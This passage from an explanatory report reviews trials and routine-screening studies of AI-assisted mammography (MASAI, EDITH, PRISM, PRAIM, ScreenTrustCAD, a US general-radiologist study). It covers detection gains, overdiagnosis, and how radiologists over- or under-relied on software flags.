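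A better test is under way. During the trial, nobody ran Transpara on the control group's mammograms. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is now running it on them and will compare how radiologists performed on low-scoring and high-scoring examinations with and without the tool's advice. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

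The comparison should be clearest for examinations that score 10, because two people read them in both groups. Any difference there would come from the advice and instructions. Among examinations with lower scores, more missed cancers in the AI group could mean that the low score reassured readers, or that nobody read the mammogram a second time. Distinguishing these explanations would require another group in which one person read each of these mammograms without knowing its score.

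### Why the result differs from CAD's

MASAI took place under conditions very different from those in which American radiologists used CAD.

| | CAD in the American registries | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | Two to four false prompts per woman | A score for every examination, marks on about 30% |
| Who used the software | Clinics chose to buy it | Random assignment |
| Comparison | Usually one reader | Two readers |
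| Readers with the software | Usually one | One for about 92% of examinations, two for most others |
| Recall rate without the software | 8.4–10.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found with the software | No clear change | 29% more |

Better software is probably a large part of the explanation. Most normal mammograms had CAD prompts, so a prompt was very weak evidence of cancer. In MASAI, about one in 14 examinations with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, as did more than one in four in the extra-high group, so a reader who takes such a warning seriously will often be right.

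Recall rates may also matter. A radiologist who recalls 2% of women must dismiss many doubtful findings, and a high score can lead her to act on the right ones. American radiologists recall more than four times as many women, so they probably already act on some of the cancers that a Swedish radiologist would dismiss. The same tool might therefore help them less.

MASAI's comparator was demanding, because two readers usually find more cancers than one. In CADET II, one reader with the older software had only matched two readers. But two people also read the examinations in which most of the cancers in MASAI's AI group were found. In the first 80,000 women, single readers with AI found 36 cancers, and pairs of readers with AI found 208. The trial shows that AI can direct a second reader to the examinations that need one. It provides much less evidence about a radiologist who reads alone with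 the software, so we can't infer from it that a single American radiologist would gain even more than 29%.

### Overdiagnosis and other criticisms

Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, which is also a concern with CAD's increase in DCIS. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial*, Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening at Queen Mary University of London, said it would have been helpful to see the grades and subtypes of the cancers. According to medwireNews (2023), a commentary published with the 2023 paper also raised the question of whether AI could recognise which tumours were able to grow and spread.

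Hernström and colleagues reported those details. Readers found 76 more cancers with AI than without it, of which 53 were invasive and 23 had not spread beyond their original site. Those 23 included 21 cases of DCIS, 12 of them high-grade and none low-grade. Readers also found 16 invasive cancers of the dangerous triple-negative type with AI, compared with six without it.

This answer is good for low-grade DCIS but weaker for invasive cancer. Grade I tumours, the least aggressive, accounted for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers (100 instead of 67). The European expert panel took the large number of small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit, but overdiagnosis would also produce such tumours.

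After two years, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355, although random assignment should have given them about the same number. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves a difference of 65. The reason for this difference is still unresolved. Some of the 65 may be due to chance. The others are either cancers that radiologists missed in double reading and that will appear later in the control group, or cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

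If double reading missed all 65 cancers, its true sensitivity was about 62%, rather than the reported 73.8%, and sensitivity with AI support was 18 percentage points higher. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, removing them lowers the AI group's sensitivity to 77% and its advantage to three points. The true advantage is probably between these two figures.

Lång's team plans to study the next screening round, which should help show whether AI found cancers earlier. If it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round. The second round will also show how long the higher detection rate lasts. Lång and colleagues accept that some of the increase may come from using a more sensitive method for the first time, which is the temporary rise that Nishikawa and Levman expected from CAD. There is already a weak sign of earlier detection. Tumours larger than 20 mm found at screening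 and large interval cancers together totalled 82 with AI and 96 without, although that difference could be due to chance.

Critics also object that the trial covered one region and one product. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, said in 2023 that others would have to repeat it many times before anyone could draw general conclusions. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez also noted that the trial used a single make of mammography machine, relied on experienced readers and lacked data on race or ethnicity.

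The researchers acknowledge these limits. Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the invited population has an immigrant background. Lång and colleagues think that differences between AI products will probably matter less than differences between radiologists. They plan to store the trial's mammograms to test updated software on them. Such tests would show whether a new version scores the cancers correctly, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.

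### The British and American trials

Two larger trials will test other arrangements. The British one, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), aims to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, according to its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). Fiona Gilbert, who also led CADET II, is one of its leaders. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would start in April 2025, but the registry lists the planned first enrolment as 1 May 2026. The trial's status in the registry is now "recruiting", but nobody has edited the entry since November 2025, so this may reflect the plan rather than an actual start.

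EDITH randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three arrangements. The first is ordinary double reading. In the second, one person reads the mammogram and the AI acts as the second reader. The third resembles MASAI. One person reads low-risk examinations, two people read high-risk ones, and the readers know the AI's result. If the readers, or a reader and the AI, disagree about a recall, other experts decide.

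Readers in EDITH's two AI groups receive the software's advice at different times, so comparing the groups may offer some evidence about reliance. In the second group, the AI's result cannot directly influence the first reading, although a reader who knows that software will check the images may still search less carefully. But the groups also differ in how many people read each examination, and the researchers plan to compare each group with double reading, not with the other. They will record interval cancers over three years and study how readers behave with different products and score thresholds. EDITH uses software from several companies, which should help to answer the objection that MASAI tested only one.

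EDITH has no group in which one person reads alone without AI. Only the American trial, the Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography (PRISM), tests what AI adds to a single reader, the setting in which CAD failed to help. It compares a radiologist using AI with a radiologist working alone. Hannah Milch, one of the trial's leaders, cites the rapid adoption of CAD as a reason for doing it, according to UCLA Health. PRISM will use Transpara at centres in five states (AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint’s AI software to be tested in $16M trial*).

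PRISM began on 15 October 2025, was recruiting in March 2026 and aims to include 400,000 participants, according to BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. At about five cancers per 1,000 women, the trial would include roughly 2,000 cancers. By comparison, the American radiologists who worked both with and without CAD probably read only about 226 cancers without it.

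A computer assigns each examination to AI-supported or unaided reading before the radiologist opens it, and she cannot add AI to an unaided reading (Veeva's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Breast Cancer Screening*). This prevents radiologists from choosing AI for the hardest cases, which Lehman and colleagues could not rule out with CAD. But because the same radiologists read both kinds of examination, the trial could miss a lasting loss of skill, which would lower their accuracy in both groups.

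In PRISM, when a radiologist opens an examination assigned to AI, the first image she sees is a one-page report of the program's risk assessment. R2's label, by contrast, required radiologists to finish reading before they saw any prompt. PRISM will therefore test a single reader under the conditions where one would expect advice to influence her most. The researchers expect to finish collecting data for their main results in March 2028 and to complete the study in March 2030.

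## How radiologists acted on deep-learning flags in routine screening

PRAIM, a large German study, and ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study, both recorded how often radiologists followed or rejected individual pieces of advice during ordinary screening. Trials such as MASAI don't show this because they compare groups of women.

### A tag and an alert

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either found it suspicious, both discussed it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman.

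Vara, a Berlin company, made the software and employed some of the researchers. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist, so the radiologist saw the tag before she opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software showed nothing until she had finished reading. If she judged the examination unsuspicious, it showed an alert with the suspicious region outlined, and she had to change her assessment or reject the alert. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert.

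The tag is therefore concurrent advice, and the alert is second-reader advice. Radiologists saw about one alert per 117 examinations, far fewer than the two to four false prompts that the older CAD software placed on every woman's mammogram. The table shows what happened to the alerts in the 260,739 examinations for which at least one of the two radiologists used the software.

| Step | Examinations | Share of the step before |
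|---|---|---|
| Suspicious enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown, because the radiologist had passed the examination | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Woman had cancer | 204 | 38% |

Those 204 cancers were 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the case when they write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, because every examination had a second reader who might have caught some. As in the sequential CAD studies, the count may also include cancers that radiologists would have found on their own if they had not expected an alert.

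Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than they accepted, and the conferences then turned down half of the accepted alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of these women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

### When radiologists choose which examinations to read with AI

Radiologists could use Vara's viewer or their usual one for each examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through Vara's viewer. Vara's AI also analysed the control group's mammograms, but nobody saw those results.

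During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists, for practical reasons, used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest. Vara's viewer had a tab that listed only the tagged examinations, so they could work through them quickly. But it lacked a synchronised zoom at first, and marks made in one viewer didn't display well in another, which was awkward at a consensus conference. Switching left the control group with a disproportionate share of suspicious mammograms, and therefore of cancers, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

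Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. Among examinations without the normal tag, they found 15.7 per 1,000 with AI and 12.5 without it. These examinations made up 41% of the AI group and 47% of the control group. If they had made up 43% of each group, as they did in the whole study, the overall rates would have been 6.9 with AI and 5.6 without it.

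The researchers also adjusted for which radiologists had read each examination. They estimated the chance that an examination would be read with AI, given its readers and whether it had the tag. They then gave each examination in the AI group a weight of one minus that chance, and each one in the control group a weight equal to the chance. Suppose two radiologists use AI for 90 of every 100 tagged examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 read without AI gets a weight of 0.9, so the weights in each group add up to 9. Readers who nearly always or nearly never used AI have little influence on the result, because almost all their examinations are in one group and there are few in the other to compare them with.

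| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | – |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.7%) |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7 to +30.8%) |
| Invasive cancers, adjusted | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3 to +21.3%) |
| DCIS, adjusted | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6 to +116.8%) |

The gain in detection appears with or without adjustment, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls holds only with it. The team tested the method on a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. The average difference in detection was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. The whole 17.6% gain is therefore unlikely to be spurious, but a smaller bias could remain. For instance, among examinations without the normal tag, 3.7% of those in the AI group were suspicious enough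 for an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group. Adjusting for the tag alone would not remove that difference, but adjusting for the readers might.

More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, which had also risen with CAD in the American registries. With AI, radiologists found fewer of the most aggressive invasive cancers and more of the least aggressive ones. Nobody can tell how much of the increase is overdiagnosis until the follow-up on interval cancers is complete.

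### Examinations tagged normal

Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on one in the alert range. Their mean times were 39 seconds with the tag and 67 seconds without it. The tag may have reassured them, but the tagged mammograms were also the easiest, and a radiologist would read those quickly anyway. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so they can't separate the two explanations.

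The hidden tags in the control group allow a better test. The next table compares examinations with the same tag, which was visible to at least one reader in the AI group and to none in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues report the counts, and the rates are calculated from those counts.

| Per 1,000 examinations tagged normal | Tag visible | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus conference | 51.9 | 50.9 |
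| Recalled | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsied | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancer found | 0.13 (20 cancers) | 0.23 (25 cancers) |

In these raw figures, radiologists recalled slightly more women when they could see the tag, but found cancer only about half as often. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers in the tagged examinations instead of 20. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce false recalls by exploiting automation bias, but the raw figures don't show such a reduction.

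The 16 missing cancers are the closest routine data come to a count of omission errors, but they are weak evidence. Chance would produce a gap this large roughly 6% of the time. The figures also aren't adjusted for radiologists' choice of viewer. A radiologist who noticed something worrying on a tagged mammogram could have switched to her old viewer to report it, which would have put the cancer in the control group. The similar rates of referral to consensus conferences suggest that this didn't happen often, but a few cases would have been enough to affect the comparison.

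Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, the alerts led radiologists to find many more cancers than that. The researchers also calculated the effect of leaving the tagged examinations unread. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read, and detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls. Human readers added little on the tagged examinations, where they recalled 95 women for each cancer they found.

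### Flags from one side only

In ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues studied 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023). Two radiologists and Lunit's program each assessed every mammogram without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged it as abnormal, two radiologists, not necessarily the original readers, discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. During this discussion, they could see the program's score and outlines. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience.

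Because every mammogram had all three assessments, the team could work out what each combination of first readers would have led to.

| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

With AI as the only first reader, screening would have found nearly as many cancers after discussion as it did with two radiologists, and recalled about half as many women. The hospital adopted the combination of one radiologist and AI in June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn in their meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, that replacing a second reader may just move work to the discussion of disagreements. In Stockholm, the change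 would save 100,000 readings for every 100,000 women and add only 1,562 discussions.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a follow-up analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covered 54,991 of the women and sorted the discussed mammograms by who had flagged them. The last column of the table shows the number of cancers found per examination flagged.

| Flagged by | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
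|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 283 |

Discussions were three times as likely to end in a recall when only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram as when only the software had. But among the women recalled, those flagged only by the software were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The pattern was the same with two flags. A flag from one radiologist alone was worth very little, because about 5 in 1,000 of the women flagged this way had cancer, the same rate as among all women screened.

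### Whether readers gave the software too little weight

The radiologists seem to have trusted each other more than they trusted the program. Dembrower and colleagues had already suggested a reason in 2023. When only the software has flagged a mammogram, the radiologists in the discussion know that two colleagues have looked at it and found nothing, which may have "nudged" them towards a negative decision. When only one radiologist has flagged it, one colleague and the software have both found nothing, but the radiologists seem to have given the software's negative result less weight than the colleague's.

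The high share of cancers among the women the radiologists recalled does not prove that they should have recalled more, because the recall figures do not show how many of the dismissed mammograms showed a cancer. If the 1,800 dismissed flags, out of 1,886 from the software alone, all pointed to harmless features that any radiologist would recognise at a glance, then the radiologists were right to recall only the other 86 women, 22% of whom had cancer. But if 1% of the 1,800 dismissed mammograms showed a cancer, the radiologists missed 18 in their discussions, almost as many as the 19 they found.

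In the follow-up paper, the researchers acknowledge that mistrust isn't the only explanation. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they note that these mammograms may contain signs that are "less obvious for a radiologist". A radiologist who sees nothing abnormal in the outlined region has a reason to dismiss it, whether a program or a person flagged it. But such signs can be real, since in all 19 cancers the program had marked the place where the biopsy later confirmed cancer. The team planned to check the dismissed flags against interval cancers.

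The evidence is firmer for the opposite mistake, giving too little weight to the lack of a flag, because the outcomes are known. After discussion, radiologists recalled 623 women whose mammograms only radiologists had flagged, and 18 of them had cancer. That is about 34 healthy women for each cancer, compared with about two when the software and at least one radiologist agreed. Whether 34 is too many depends on how many false alarms a programme will accept to find one cancer. American radiologists recall about 20 healthy women for each cancer they find, so 34 isn't extreme by their standards.

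The British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used old mammograms from 50,000 women for whom any later cancers were known. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases as they normally would, including those where the first reader disagreed with the AI or human second reader. They corrected many of the program's false alarms, but also dismissed correct flags for some women who were later diagnosed with an interval cancer or with cancer at the next screen. Recalling those women might not always have led to an earlier diagnosis, since further tests might have found nothing at that stage.

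How often radiologists recalled women after a software flag also varied widely between programmes. In PRAIM, 24% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a recall, compared with 4.6% of the flags from the software alone in Stockholm. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a service in which the software flagged 2,606 examinations for an extra review after double reading. The reviewers recalled 70 more women (2.7% of those flagged), of whom 24 had cancer.

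The thresholds probably explain part of the difference. Vara's program flagged 1.5% of examinations and the Stockholm program flagged 5.7%, so an alert in Germany was stronger evidence of cancer. German radiologists also saw the alert while they were still deciding, and didn't have to overrule two colleagues to act on it. If that is the main reason, radiologists in Stockholm may take the software's flags more seriously now that only one colleague reads each mammogram first.

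### General radiologists in the United States

Most American women have their mammograms read by general radiologists, who also interpret other kinds of images. In July 2026 Matthew McCabe of the software company DeepHealth and his colleagues published a study in *Radiology* comparing such radiologists' results before and after their practices introduced the company's program. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that the study included 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists. They worked at 109 facilities belonging to five community practices, according to a conference abstract, *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*.

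While the radiologist read the mammogram, the program drew boxes around possible lesions and categorized each one by how suspicious it was. If the radiologist decided against a recall but the program rated the examination as suspicious, a specialist reviewed it.

| | General radiologists before | General radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 3.76 | 4.99 |
| Recall rate | 9.06% | 10.4% |
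| Share of recalled women with cancer | 3.38% | 3.89% |

The company announcement *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026) reports an adjusted 32.7% increase in general radiologists' cancer detection. Specialists using the same software found 4.76 cancers per 1,000, statistically similar to the general radiologists' rate, and their detection did not change significantly. The general radiologists recalled roughly 11 to 14 more women for each extra cancer found, depending on which published figures are used, compared with 24 to 30 women recalled per cancer before the change.

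By contrast, Fenton's studies of CAD, which made the same kind of before-and-after comparison in American clinics, found no clear gain in detection. Both results share the weaknesses of that design, and some of the 32.7% may be temporary.

A larger difficulty is that the new workflow added human review as well as software. A general radiologist used to be the only reader, but now a specialist checks some of the mammograms she judges normal. If the specialists found most of the extra cancers, the general radiologists may have improved very little. That would also help explain why the specialists gained less, since a review by another specialist adds no new expertise. Alternatively, the software's boxes may have helped the weaker readers most, as CAD seemed to do in the London trial.

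The review may also change how a general radiologist reads. She may pass a doubtful case because she expects a specialist to catch any cancer, or recall it so that she isn't found to have missed one. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that awareness of the review may have affected recall rates. They had no data on interval cancers, so they couldn't count the cancers that both the radiologist and the program missed.

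Pesapane compares this study with Taib's eye-tracking experiment, in which readers did much worse when the software missed a cancer, and attributes the difference to the human reader. A simpler explanation is how the cases were selected. Taib and colleagues chose many cases the software had gotten wrong, while the American radiologists read mammograms as they came in, and the software was presumably right about most of them.

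### What a programme would have to log

The routine screening records show that radiologists relied on the software too little and, less certainly, that they also relied on it too much. Radiologists in Stockholm gave the software's output less weight than the results seem to justify, whether or not it had flagged the mammogram. The German radiologists may have missed a few cancers because the software had tagged the mammograms normal. The two findings are compatible, because a radiologist can doubt the software when its result differs from hers and still search less carefully when it has tagged a mammogram normal.

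The evidence for underuse is stronger partly because it is easier to collect. The software can record when a radiologist rejects an alert, but not when she looks less carefully at a mammogram because the software tagged it normal. Her decision then looks like any other correct negative until a cancer appears.

Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a brief note every time they overrule the software or it overrules them. These notes would capture rejected flags, but not cancers that both the reader and the software miss, because there is no disagreement to record. To find those, a programme needs to record four things for every examination: the software's output, even if nobody saw it; the reader's decision before seeing that output, if the workflow allows one; who changed the decision and at what stage; and any cancer diagnosed before or at the next screen, with its position in the breast.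 PRAIM recorded most of this for alerts. It could not record an unaided decision for tagged examinations, because the tag appeared in the worklist from the start.

Even a complete log wouldn't show what the same reader would have done without the tag. A programme could find out by hiding the tag on a random half of qualifying examinations. This would also show whether radiologists read tagged mammograms faster because of the tag or because they are easy to read. Measuring the effect on cancers would take much longer because there are so few of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in PRAIM's raw figures, a programme would need about 265,000 qualifying examinations in each half, which means screening more than 900,000 women.

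Random assignment could also test whether radiologists mistrust the software or can't see what it has marked. The programme would show the people in the consensus discussion an outlined region without saying whether a colleague or the software had flagged it. If they still dismissed most of the software's flags, mistrust could not be the reason.
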